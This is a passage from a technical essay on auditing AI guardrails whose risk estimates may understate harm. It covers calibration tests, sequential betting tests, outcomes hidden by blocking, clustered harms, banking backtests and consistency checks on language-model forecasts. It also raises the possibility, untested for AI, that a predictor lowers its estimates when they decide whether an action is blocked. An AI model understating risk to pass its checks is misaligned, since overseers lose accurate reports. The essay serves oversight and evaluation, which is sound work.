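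An intercept fitted together with a free slope describes the predictor at an estimate of 50%, where the log-odds are zero, but a guardrail's estimates may all be far below that. This can make the intercept misleading. If a predictor is exactly right when it estimates 1% but has a slope of 0.8, its intercept is about −0.92, which seems to show that it greatly overestimates risk. Yet when it estimates 0.1%, the true risk is about 0.16%. The auditor can avoid this confusion by holding the slope at 1 when testing for a shift, then fitting the slope separately to see whether overconfidence explains the result. Random noise in the estimates also pulls the slope below 1, so a low slope alone is not evidence of a directional bias.

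Another option is to draw a flexible curve of observed frequency against stated risk, but Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. They recommend against the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts the estimates into groups, usually ten, and compares predicted with observed counts. Among other faults, its p-value does not show the type or size of the error, and the test squares the differences, which discards their sign.

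With enough data, all of these tests will reject perfect prediction for departures too small to matter, which is why Lai and colleagues call it an unrealistic benchmark. An auditor of a guardrail that handles many requests should therefore decide in advance how much underestimation is tolerable. If the operator can tolerate true odds up to 10% higher than estimated, the null hypothesis becomes $a \le \ln 1.1$, or about 0.095, and only a larger shift counts as systematic underestimation.

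### Checking the outcomes as they arrive

An auditor who plans to collect 4,800 outcomes will want to look earlier, because a biased guardrail does damage while the audit runs. But with an ordinary p-value, the false positive rate of 0.001 applies only to one look at a sample size chosen beforehand. Stopping early at a significant result raises that rate, because each extra look is another chance for random variation to produce one, and an auditor who stops there never sees later data that might have reversed it. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated tests that compare two forecasters and found that a nominal rate of 0.05 could rise to 0.15. With no limit on the number of looks, an auditor would eventually flag even a perfectly calibrated predictor.

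Waiting until the end of a test period to check the results can also hide bias. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year. If the model is biased in one direction for six months and in the opposite direction for the next six, the full-year results may show no bias, and the forecaster will miss both.

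Betting against forecasts is a way to monitor them continuously. Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, imagines a skeptic who starts with $1 and bets against a weather forecaster each day at the forecaster's own odds, never risking more than the money they have. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, every bet is fair, and no strategy can be expected to make money. A skeptic who turns $1 into $1,000 has strong evidence against the forecaster, because the chance of doing so through luck alone is at most one in a thousand. If the chance were higher, skeptics who stopped betting at $1,000 would end up with more than $1 on average, so the bets would not have been fair.

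The payoff from a $1 bet is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor multiplies the e-values together as outcomes arrive and flags the predictor if the product ever reaches $1/\alpha$. Ville's inequality guarantees that the false positive rate stays at or below $\alpha$, however often the auditor checks the product.

For risk estimates, Henzi and Ziegel show that the bet that grows fastest is a likelihood ratio. If the predictor says $p$ and the auditor suspects that the true risk is a higher number, $\pi_1$, the auditor's money is multiplied by

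$$\frac{\pi_1}{p}\ \text{after a harm, and}\quad \frac{1-\pi_1}{1-p}\ \text{after no harm.}$$

The null hypothesis is that the true risk is at most $p$, so an auditor cannot expect to win by betting against a predictor that overestimates risk.

In the worked example, $p$ is 0.5% and $\pi_1$ is 1%. Each harm doubles the money, and each harmless outcome costs about 0.5% of it, so one harm pays for about 138 harmless outcomes. If the true risk is 1%, the average gain in the logarithm of the money is

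$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.005} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.995} \approx 0.0019$$

per query. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Reaching 1,000 to 1 takes $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats, and so about 3,550 queries on average, or slightly more because the final doubling usually overshoots the target. If the true risk is 0.5%, the money tends to shrink instead, typically to less than half a cent from $1 after 3,550 queries.

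That average is lower than the 4,800 outcomes of the fixed test, but individual runs vary a great deal. The bet reaches 1,000 to 1 within 4,800 queries in somewhat more than three-quarters of runs, and an auditor who wants a 90% chance of reaching it has to be prepared to continue to about 6,500. Henzi and Ziegel identify lower power as the drawback of being able to stop at any time. For a guardrail in daily use, this drawback often seems worth accepting, since the auditor catches most biased predictors sooner and can keep going when the evidence is promising but incomplete.

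The choice of $\pi_1$ also matters. If the auditor bets on a true risk of 2% when it is really 1%, the money shrinks on average, even though the predictor is biased. Betting on 0.75% still works and takes about 4,400 queries on average, so a cautious guess is safer. The auditor may also revise the guess between bets, provided they place each bet before knowing its outcome.

Real risk estimates differ from query to query, so it is easier to bet that the true odds are $R$ times the stated odds. The multiplier for query $i$ is then

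$$E_i = \frac{R^{Y_i}}{1-\hat p_i + R\,\hat p_i}$$

with $R = e^{\delta}$ in the shift model. Hospitals already use the logarithm of this expression to monitor surgery. In *Debate*, a comparison of ways to track surgeons' results, each patient's expected risk of death takes the place of $\hat p_i$. The chart described there also resets to zero whenever its total would fall below it, so that a run of good results cannot hide a later decline. Resetting gives up the protection of Ville's inequality, because the chart will raise a false alarm sooner or later.

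*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a related sequential test to records of 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. The test was set to signal when the odds of death were at least double those expected. Over 83 hospital-years, it raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's public reports had identified five cases at two hospitals. This is encouraging for the method, but hospitals record deaths within 30 days of surgery far more reliably than anyone records harm from an AI agent's actions.

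A successful bet shows that the predictor underestimated risk on at least some queries, not that it did so on average. Henzi and Ziegel stress that their null hypothesis is strong because it must hold at every step. A predictor with large errors in both directions could therefore lose to a bettor who had learned which of its estimates were too low. To test for an average bias, the auditor should bet the same $R$ on every query and check the result against the simple count.

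### Outcomes that never appear

A guardrail's decisions determine which outcomes the auditor sees. When it blocks an action, nobody learns whether that action would have caused harm. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and bail is a standard example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one can observe whether the defendant would have committed a crime after release, which is what the risk tool tries to predict. Medicine has a version called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work in 1983. Doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, so estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong for the rest.

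Missing outcomes for blocked actions only partly limit a test for underestimation. If the guardrail blocks at 10%, the auditor sees outcomes only for estimates below 10%, but those are the approved actions, which can cause harm. The guardrail decides from the estimate, before the outcome exists, so the observed-minus-expected test remains valid on approved actions alone if the predictor is calibrated at every level of risk. If the predictor is noisy, looking only at low estimates itself distorts the comparison. The auditor also learns nothing about overestimates above the threshold and must estimate the regression slope from a narrow range of low estimates.

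A second safeguard can hide a predictor's underestimation. Suppose the predictor approves 4,800 actions at a stated risk of 0.5%, which implies 24 harms, but 48 of the actions would cause harm. If a human reviewer stops half of those 48, only 24 harms occur and the estimate looks accurate. Because the reviewer used information that the estimate did not include, the actions carried out are safer as a group than the actions the predictor judged. The auditor should also count the stopped actions and assess what each would have done.

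Unnoticed harms have the same effect. If users report only half of the harms before the audit ends, the count again falls from 48 to 24. An auditor who knows roughly what share of harms is reported can correct for this by multiplying the expected count by that share. Without that figure, a clean result is little evidence against underestimation, but a flag is still evidence for it because missed harms can only lower the count, though false reports can raise it.

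Researchers have several ways to recover some of what selection hides, none of them free:

- Extrapolation fills in the missing outcomes with a model fitted to the observed ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses this approach, but notes that average loss over the whole population cannot be determined without further assumptions.
- Differences between decision-makers help if some approve cases that others would block. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences, as when several judges or loan officers apply different rules. An operator could create the same situation by randomly assigning actions to guardrails with slightly different thresholds.
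- Running a random sample of blocked actions in a sealed copy of the system would reveal some of their consequences directly. This is practical for deleting files, and useless for harms that depend on how people react.

The random thresholds and sealed copies carry these ideas over to guardrails by argument.

Retraining a predictor only on approved cases can make its risk estimates worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is trained only on the cases it accepted, all of which have the same outcome. The resulting model can be arbitrarily far from the correct one. By analogy, a predictor retrained only on approvals that mostly went well could estimate steadily lower risk for such actions, while the cases that would correct it stay blocked.

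### Tests on guard models and forecasters

Recent studies of guard models avoid the problem of missing outcomes by comparing the model's probabilities with labels instead of later harm. Every item has a label, including those a guardrail would block.

Hu found all six general-purpose models overconfident on such labels and corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by one fitted number. This cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. In the recalibration regression, temperature scaling adjusts the slope but leaves the intercept at zero, so it cannot move an estimate across 50%. OLMo-2-7B therefore still missed 54% of harmful items afterward. Two of OpenAI's smaller models also erred toward missing harm in Hu's tests, though less strongly. GPT-5.4-mini missed 19% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, while GPT-4.1-mini missed 25% and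 wrongly flagged 6%.

The share of harmful items in a benchmark also affects the intercept. Hu's balanced set is suitable for comparing two kinds of error, but it does not resemble ordinary traffic. *Safety Reconstructed* reports a calibration error of 0.0875 for its new guard model, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, but its formula for the probability that a text is unsafe assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 1% of real texts were unsafe, the same evidence should give odds that a text is unsafe 99 times lower. A model with an intercept near zero on a balanced benchmark could therefore greatly overestimate risk in use, so an auditor has to repeat the test on data with a realistic share of harmful items.

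Some developers shift risk scores upward on purpose. *CORA* (2026) trains a model to score the risk of each action an agent proposes on a phone, and gives harmful examples extra weight in training because they are rare. If harmful examples count $\omega$ times as much, the ideal score has odds $\omega$ times too high, which shifts its log-odds upward by $\ln\omega$. That is reasonable for CORA, which uses a separate calibration step to set its blocking threshold. But anyone who tested the raw scores as probabilities would first have to subtract $\ln\omega$ from their log-odds. Otherwise, a weight of 3 would hide the downward shift of 1.10 in the file-deletion example.

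Language models' forecasts of world events can be compared with what happened. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored 23 models on 1,367 resolved events. It highlights results for selected models, all of which were better calibrated than the prediction market it used as a baseline. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found models decently calibrated for events with less than a 10% chance, but overconfident about events they considered likely. In one case, a model was nearly certain of events that happened half the time.

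These results are reassuring about ordinary forecasting questions but are weak evidence about rare harms. A predictor that states a risk of 0.5% when the true risk is 1% is wrong by a factor of two, yet the gap on a calibration plot is only half a percentage point, too small to see. Even if all 1,367 events had been possible harms with a stated risk of 0.5%, the sample would have been barely large enough to detect a threefold underestimate with 90% power.

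## Allowing for rare and clustered harms

The figure of 4,800 outcomes for detecting a doubled risk applies only if harms occur independently. But a single cause often produces several harms. If a coding agent wrongly assumes that a certain folder has a backup, it may delete that folder in every project it works on. Fifty such losses all come from one mistake, so an auditor learns much less from them than from fifty unrelated losses.

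### The design effect

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a total. Suppose queries come in clusters of $m$, each query has a risk $p$, and the outcomes of any two queries in the same cluster have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the number of harms in a cluster is then $m\,p(1-p)$ from the individual queries plus $m(m-1)\,r\,p(1-p)$ from the pairs. Dividing the sum by the first term gives

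$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)r.$$

With clusters of 50 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. To keep the same false positive rate and power, the auditor needs 5.9 times as many outcomes, or about 28,000 instead of 4,800. Without that increase, the 4,800 clustered outcomes provide only as much information as about 810 independent ones.

Even a correlation of 0.1 is strong when harms are rare. If each query has a 0.5% risk of harm, one harm raises the risk for every other query in its cluster to about 10%.

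An auditor who ignores clustering will flag too many sound predictors. In this example the standard deviation of $Z_{\text{OE}}$ is about 2.4 instead of 1, so a threshold of 3.09 gives a false positive rate of roughly 10% instead of 0.1%. Dividing $Z_{\text{OE}}$ by 2.4 corrects for this. If the auditor doesn't know $r$, they can add up observed minus expected harms within each cluster and estimate the variance from how much those totals vary. This method requires dozens of clusters, and it fails if an unrecognized cause links clusters that look separate.

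When betting against the predictor, the auditor can multiply the payoffs together only if the predictor could take earlier outcomes into account in its later estimates. If the predictor gives a batch of estimates before any outcomes arrive, the auditor should average the payoffs within the batch and multiply only the averages across batches. This works because an average of e-values is still an e-value, however strongly the outcomes are correlated.

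### The Basel traffic-light test

Bank supervisors have probably been testing risk models for underestimation longer than anyone else. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, published its method in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each day, a bank states its value-at-risk, an amount that its trading losses should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, which is about a year.

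Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. Under the current rules, the zone affects how much capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) the bank must have. The requirement includes a multiplier, which is 1.50 in the green zone, rises in steps from 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone.

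The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates for each possible threshold. The table shows them as the chance that a model reaches each zone.

| True share of days with an exception | Chance of 5 or more exceptions | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 87.2% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 99.5% | 80.5% |

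A model with twice the stated rate of exceptions stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time and avoids the red zone 97% of the time. The Committee concluded that no single threshold would keep both kinds of error low, so it created the amber zone, where supervisors should encourage the bank to provide more information about its model before they act. More data would also help, but detecting a doubled exception rate with 90% power and a 0.1% false positive rate would take about 2,400 trading days, or more than nine years, by the sample-size formula used for 4,800 outcomes.

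These error rates also assume that the 250 days are independent, but real exceptions cluster. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports from 16 large commercial banks for 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models would produce. But the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and 0.15 afterward. Like the weather forecaster's full-year check, a single test of the whole period would have missed the excess in the crisis years.

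### Defaults with a common cause

Banks also estimate the probability that each borrower will default within a year. A recession pushes many borrowers into default together, and the standard way to describe this is the one-factor model. In this model, borrower $i$ has a financial strength

$$A_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,M + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $M$ is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the borrower's own luck. Both have a standard normal distribution, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two borrowers' strengths. A borrower defaults if $A_i$ falls below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the long-run default probability and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. In a year when the economy is in state $M$, each borrower's default probability is therefore

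$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,M}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right).$$

If $p$ is 1% and $\rho$ is 5%, this is about 0.85% in a median year and 3.2% in a once-in-a-century bad year. In that bad year, a bank with accurate long-run estimates will seem to have underestimated risk by a factor of about three.

*Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* gives an example with 1,000 borrowers, a stated default probability of 1%, and 19 defaults. If defaults are independent, the chance of 19 or more is 0.7%, so a test at the 1% level rejects the bank's estimate. If the correlation in borrowers' financial strength, $\rho$, is 5%, the chance is 11.1%, and the test does not reject it. The design effect explains the difference. A $\rho$ of 5% produces a correlation of only about 0.004 between actual defaults, but all 1,000 borrowers belong to one cluster, so the design effect is still about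 5.

Adding borrowers doesn't solve this problem. With a default correlation of 0.004, a single year of data never gives more information than about 240 independent borrowers would, however many the bank has. If the true default probability is 2%, twice what the bank states, a test with a 5% false positive rate would detect the underestimate about 85% of the time with 1,000 independent borrowers. In the one-factor model, the test would detect it only about a third of the time, even with unlimited borrowers.

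The auditor needs more years of data instead. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* simulates a test that compares the average default rate over five years with the bank's estimate and estimates the noise from how much the rate varied between years. The test needs no assumption about how borrowers within a year are related, but its power is modest. For a stated probability of 2% and a nominal false positive rate of 10%, it flagged a true probability of 2.5% in only 30.1% of simulations, though it flagged 5% almost every time. An auditor could extend the method to a guardrail by analogy, treating each month or each new version of an agent as a "year."

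Tasche, in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, used a similar model to set thresholds for default estimates that allow for correlation between defaults. Bad years also tend to follow bad years. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, corrected for both kinds of correlation. They studied loans by 45 EU banks to small and medium-sized companies from 2017 to 2024. Banks sort such borrowers into grades, each with its own default probability. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test that assumes independence flagged grades containing 16.7% of the loans by value, while the corrected test flagged grades containing about 3%.

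So most of the apparent underestimation could have come from borrowers defaulting together. But correcting for this makes real underestimation harder to detect, because a bank whose estimates are too low looks much like a bank that has had a bad year.

Casellina and colleagues also show why auditors shouldn't rely on an average across banks. Stated default probabilities looked cautious overall, at about 1.5 times the observed default rates, but at the tenth percentile of banks they were only about half the observed rate. Because one bank's spare capital cannot cover another's losses, caution at some banks doesn't make up for underestimation at others.

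### Low estimates where they paid

A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, so it has a reason to underreport. Begley and colleagues checked whether exceptions became more common after a bank's equity fell, when raising new capital is most expensive. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, so exceptions should still occur on 1% of days. But when a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, more than twice the overall average. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter.

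Another possible explanation is that the banks short of capital had worse models during the crisis. To distinguish this from deliberate bias, Begley and colleagues compared banks just above and just below the limit of the green zone. Banks that have crossed the limit already face much of the extra scrutiny, so they have less to lose from further exceptions. Banks just above the limit had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. Past exceptions may themselves be a sign of a poor model, so the better evidence of deliberate bias is that the link between low equity and later exceptions was also stronger above the limit.

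*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) makes a more direct comparison. From 2007, large German banks moved their loans in stages to a system in which the capital requirement depended on the bank's own default estimates. During the transition, two banks could lend to the same company when only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital. In the shift model, that is a $\delta$ of roughly 0.25 to 0.34.

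The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew about the risk. But Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimate when an existing loan moved to the new system. The underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform, which the researchers compare to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have an incentive to influence it. Incentives can therefore bias estimates downward without anyone going back to lower individual estimates.

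*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found a similar pattern in loans shared by several banks, where the banks with less capital reported lower risk. All of these findings could arise without the kind of coordination that some banks engaged in over the Libor interest rate. *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a later review by Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), recommends simpler rules and strong equity requirements, which would make a bank's safety depend less on its own estimates.

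An auditor could copy the German comparison by asking a predictor about the same action in two settings, one where a high estimate blocks the action and one where the estimate has no effect. The banking evidence gives a reason to try this, but it doesn't show that AI predictors respond to such incentives.

### The failure of mortgage ratings

Before 2008, rating agencies gave their highest grades to many securities backed by pools of American mortgages. The safest securities from each pool lost money only if an unusually large share of the loans defaulted, so their ratings depended heavily on how likely homeowners were to default together.

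A pool of 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, might back a security that pays in full unless more than 15 of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 27,000. In the one-factor model with $\rho$ at 20%, it is about 1 in 20. A loss is over a thousand times more likely in the second case, but checking each mortgage's estimate separately would not reveal this, as with the shared fault in the chatbot example.

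The agencies' models included some correlation between defaults, but too little. When house prices fell across the whole country, homeowners in many regions defaulted together, and highly rated securities failed together too. Some of these securities were backed by slices of other mortgage securities, which made them even more sensitive to a common shock. Besides underestimating correlation, the agencies had underestimated the risk of individual loans, and the companies selling the securities paid for the ratings.

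A good record before the crash was weak evidence that the ratings were sound, because the thousands of securities that had performed well all depended on the same housing market, which had mostly been rising for years. A guardrail's record may be similarly uninformative if the thousands of actions it has approved were all by the same agent, on the same software. If the operator is worried about many failures at once, the auditor should ask the predictor directly for the probability of, for example, more than 15 harmful deletions in a week, and test those estimates too.

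### Harms that have never happened

The worst harms may never have happened. If 4,800 independent actions have caused no disaster, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 0.06% per action. If the actions are clustered, with a design effect of 5.9, the limit rises to about 0.4%. Neither limit is low enough to rule out that the predictor puts the risk at 0.0001% when it is really 0.01%.

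One response is to stop relying on the estimates. Banking Day's *Basel Committee to limit use of IRB* reports that the Committee proposed to stop letting banks use their own models for loans to other banks and large companies, because defaults on these loans are so rare that their probability is hard to estimate reliably. A guardrail could similarly block certain actions regardless of the predictor's estimate.

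Another option is to test the predictor on a milder event that usually comes before the disaster. Suppose an agent can cause a disaster only by wrongly deleting a database whose backup then fails:

$$\Pr(\text{disaster}) = \Pr(\text{wrongful deletion}) \times \Pr(\text{backup fails} \mid \text{wrongful deletion}).$$

If the predictor puts the first probability at 0.5% and the second at 1%, its estimate for the disaster is 0.005%. Detecting a doubled risk takes about 480,000 outcomes if the auditor counts disasters, but only 4,800 if they count wrongful deletions.

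This shortcut assumes that the disaster can happen only through the milder event and that the predictor is right about how likely the second step is. If backups really fail 10% of the time, the disaster estimate is ten times too low, and a test on deletions won't reveal it. The auditor could check the second step separately by trying to restore a sample of backups. For harms with no comparable test, such as an attack that has never been attempted, the second probability may be as hard to check as the probability of the disaster.

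The Basel test has a similar gap. The capital requirement is based on possible losses over longer periods, but supervisors test one-day estimates because a bank's holdings change too much over several days for a useful comparison. They must assume that a model accurate about ordinary bad days is also a fair guide to longer and more severe losses. Using milder events to test AI guardrails extends the same reasoning.

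A different approach is to extrapolate from the tail, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. A prompt that usually gets a safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. The paper calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. The auditor measures it for a modest number of prompts, then uses the riskiest ones to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set.

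For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.1%. From the first threshold to the second, the negative logarithm of the probability, $-\ln p$, falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a drop of a quarter. The method assumes that it falls by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. After two more tenfold increases it is 3.89, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 2%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

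The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority must have been much further off. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts.

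The forecast depends on the tail following the same pattern beyond the data, and on later prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, while a widely used model may answer billions of prompts.

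The method forecasts how often a model behaves badly, so an auditor would have to compare a separate predictor's risk estimates against those forecasts. The elicitation probabilities must come from observed behavior, because if the auditor extrapolated from the predictor's own estimates, any underestimation would carry over into the forecast and the two would appear to agree.

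## Testing a predictor against its own answers

When harms are too rare to count, an auditor can compare the predictor's answers with one another. This requires no outcome data, so it works even for disasters that have never happened. The auditor can check whether the answers contradict each other, are lower when a question presents an event as a harm, or drift upward as evidence comes in. Researchers have tested language models for contradictions and drift, though mostly on general questions rather than estimates of harm.

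### Logical consistency

If a predictor gives a 20% chance that a deletion destroys the only copy of a file, it should give an 80% chance that it doesn't. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten checks of this kind. A paraphrase should get the same probability as the original question. Two events together should be no more likely than either one alone. The probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of both.

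To measure violations, Paleka and colleagues imagine a trader who bets at the model's stated probabilities. If the answers contradict each other, the trader can lock in a profit whatever happens, and the size of that profit is the score. For a statement with probability $p$ and its negation with probability $q$, it is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right),$$

which is zero when $p+q=1$. A pair fails at 0.01, which is roughly the score for answers of 50% and 60%.

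Suppose a predictor cuts the odds to a third when asked about a harm, but not when asked about the harm's absence. For a real risk of 20%, it answers 7.7% and 80%, and the pair scores 0.033, a clear failure. For a real risk of 1%, it answers 0.34% and 99%, and the pair passes with a score of 0.002. An auditor of rare harms therefore has to combine many pairs and keep the sign of each gap. The log-odds of a consistent pair sum to zero, but this predictor's pairs sum to −1.10 on average. If each answer has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 32 pairs would detect the bias with 90% power and a false positive rate of 0.001.

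Paleka and colleagues also checked whether consistent models forecast better. They tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on events that happened after the models' training data ended. Violations of the conditional-probability check correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score (lower is better) on questions from forecasting sites, and at 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent models were, if anything, less accurate. Some of the link exists because more capable models do better at many tasks. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

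These models are now old, and they were far from consistent. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. Paleka and colleagues also tried adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. The Brier score combines all kinds of error, so even a correlation of 0.92 doesn't show that a consistent model is free of directional bias.

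### Newer consistency tests

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) replaces separate checks with a search for the most profitable bet across a set of related questions. The search relies on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a guaranteed profit is impossible exactly when a single assignment of probabilities fits all the answers. In one example, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.3% for the range next to it, and 81.7% for the two combined, although the two ranges add up to only 78.3%. A trader who bets on each range and against the combination makes about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock does.

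Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the stake, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence depended heavily on the prompt, and irrelevant details could make the answers ten times less coherent.

Some of this inconsistency may come from wording alone. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that separate calls to a model have separate contexts, so the laws of probability do not by themselves require the answers to agree. It also collects answers to a paraphrase of each statement. An auditor can do the same to check whether asking about "no harm" changes the answer more than ordinary rewording does.

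A consistency check can also reveal the direction of a bias without using the correct answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. Exactly one of three labels applied to each of their 160 items, so the probabilities for the three labels should add up to 1. Jev's added up to 1.14 on average, or 0.38 per label instead of one third, so on average it overestimated how likely a label was to apply.

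An auditor could apply the same method to harm by asking separately for the chances that a deleted file is fully recovered, partly lost or completely lost. If the predictor lowers only its estimates for the two kinds of loss, the three answers will add up to less than 100%. But the total doesn't show which answer is wrong, because a low estimate for full recovery would have the same effect.

The result also depends on how the auditor obtains the probability. Li and colleagues also tested the language model Qwen3.8-27B on pairs of a statement and its negation. The two probabilities in a pair added up to about 0.74 on average when they read them from the model's first output token, and to about 1.05 when they asked the model to write them out. The auditor should therefore test the same form of output that the guardrail uses.

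Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, show why even well-calibrated models need consistency checks. They compared a model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, after giving it the answer to the first. The second step is always at least as easy as the whole question, but the model was less confident about it 31% of the time. Common ways of reducing calibration error did not reduce these violations. Two other measures of confidence seemed more consistent, but mainly because their values were nearly always close to 100%, and multiplying such values gives a result that is also close to 100%. Risk estimates that are all close to zero would pass many consistency checks for the same reason.

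### Matched questions about harm

A predictor may be consistent within each form of question but give lower estimates when an event sounds harmful. Test designers have a similar problem. A mathematics question about cricket may be harder for students who have never seen the game than for students who have, even if both groups are equally good at mathematics. This is called differential item functioning, which means that people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering correctly. Designers look for it by comparing the groups at each level of ability, since the groups may also differ in ability.

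For a predictor, the two groups can be two wordings of the same event. One might be "a customer will permanently lose some records" and the other "the number of stored copies will be zero." The level of risk replaces ability, and an estimate that reaches the guardrail's threshold replaces a correct answer. This extension of the method to risk estimates rests on argument.

The invented figures below show how often estimates reached a 10% threshold in an operator's logs. The auditor grouped the cases by visible risk factors, such as the lack of a recent backup.

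| Risk factors | Neutral wording | Harm wording | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 24 of 240 | 2 of 60 | 3.2 |
| Some | 40 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 3.0 |
| Many | 45 of 60 | 120 of 240 | 3.0 |
| All cases | 109 of 400 | 140 of 400 | 0.7 |

Overall, the harm wording reached the threshold more often, but only because people used it for riskier cases. At every level of risk, it reached the threshold less often. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the levels without mixing them. At level $k$, let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the numbers of neutral questions that did and did not reach the threshold, $c_k$ and $d_k$ the same numbers for harm questions, and $N_k$ the total. Then

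$$\text{OR}_{\text{MH}}=\frac{\sum_k a_k d_k/N_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k/N_k}=\frac{4.64+16.4+18}{1.44+5.4+6}\approx 3.04.$$

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the wording made no difference. Here, estimates for the neutral wording had about three times the odds of reaching the threshold. If the wording had no effect, we would expect about 83 estimates for neutral questions to reach it, but 109 did, which is more than five standard deviations higher. The ratio compares how often estimates reached the threshold, so it doesn't mean that the estimated odds were three times too low.

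The auditor must not group cases by the predictor's own harm estimates, because this would hide the bias. The groups must also be narrow enough that the cases in each have similar risk. If the harm wording lowers estimates for risky actions but raises them for safe ones, the effects can cancel in the combined ratio, so the auditor should also check each risk level separately.

A better design is to ask about every case in both wordings and average the difference in log-odds. With the same noise as before, this design needs about 425 pairs to detect a difference of 0.3. Khullar and colleagues used this paired design to compare fresh and follow-up ratings.

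Rewording doesn't help if the predictor detects the harm in both versions and underestimates its probability equally. The auditor then needs a harmless event known to be just as likely. For example, two disks of the same model, age and workload should be equally likely to fail this month, even if one holds family photographs and the other holds temporary files. If the predictor consistently gives the disk with photographs a lower chance of failing, its estimates depend on how bad the failure would be.

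### Estimates that drift upward

A predictor's estimate should already account for what new evidence is likely to show. If the predictor expects its estimate to be higher tomorrow, it should raise the estimate today. Its estimates may rise or fall, but the average change should be zero. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

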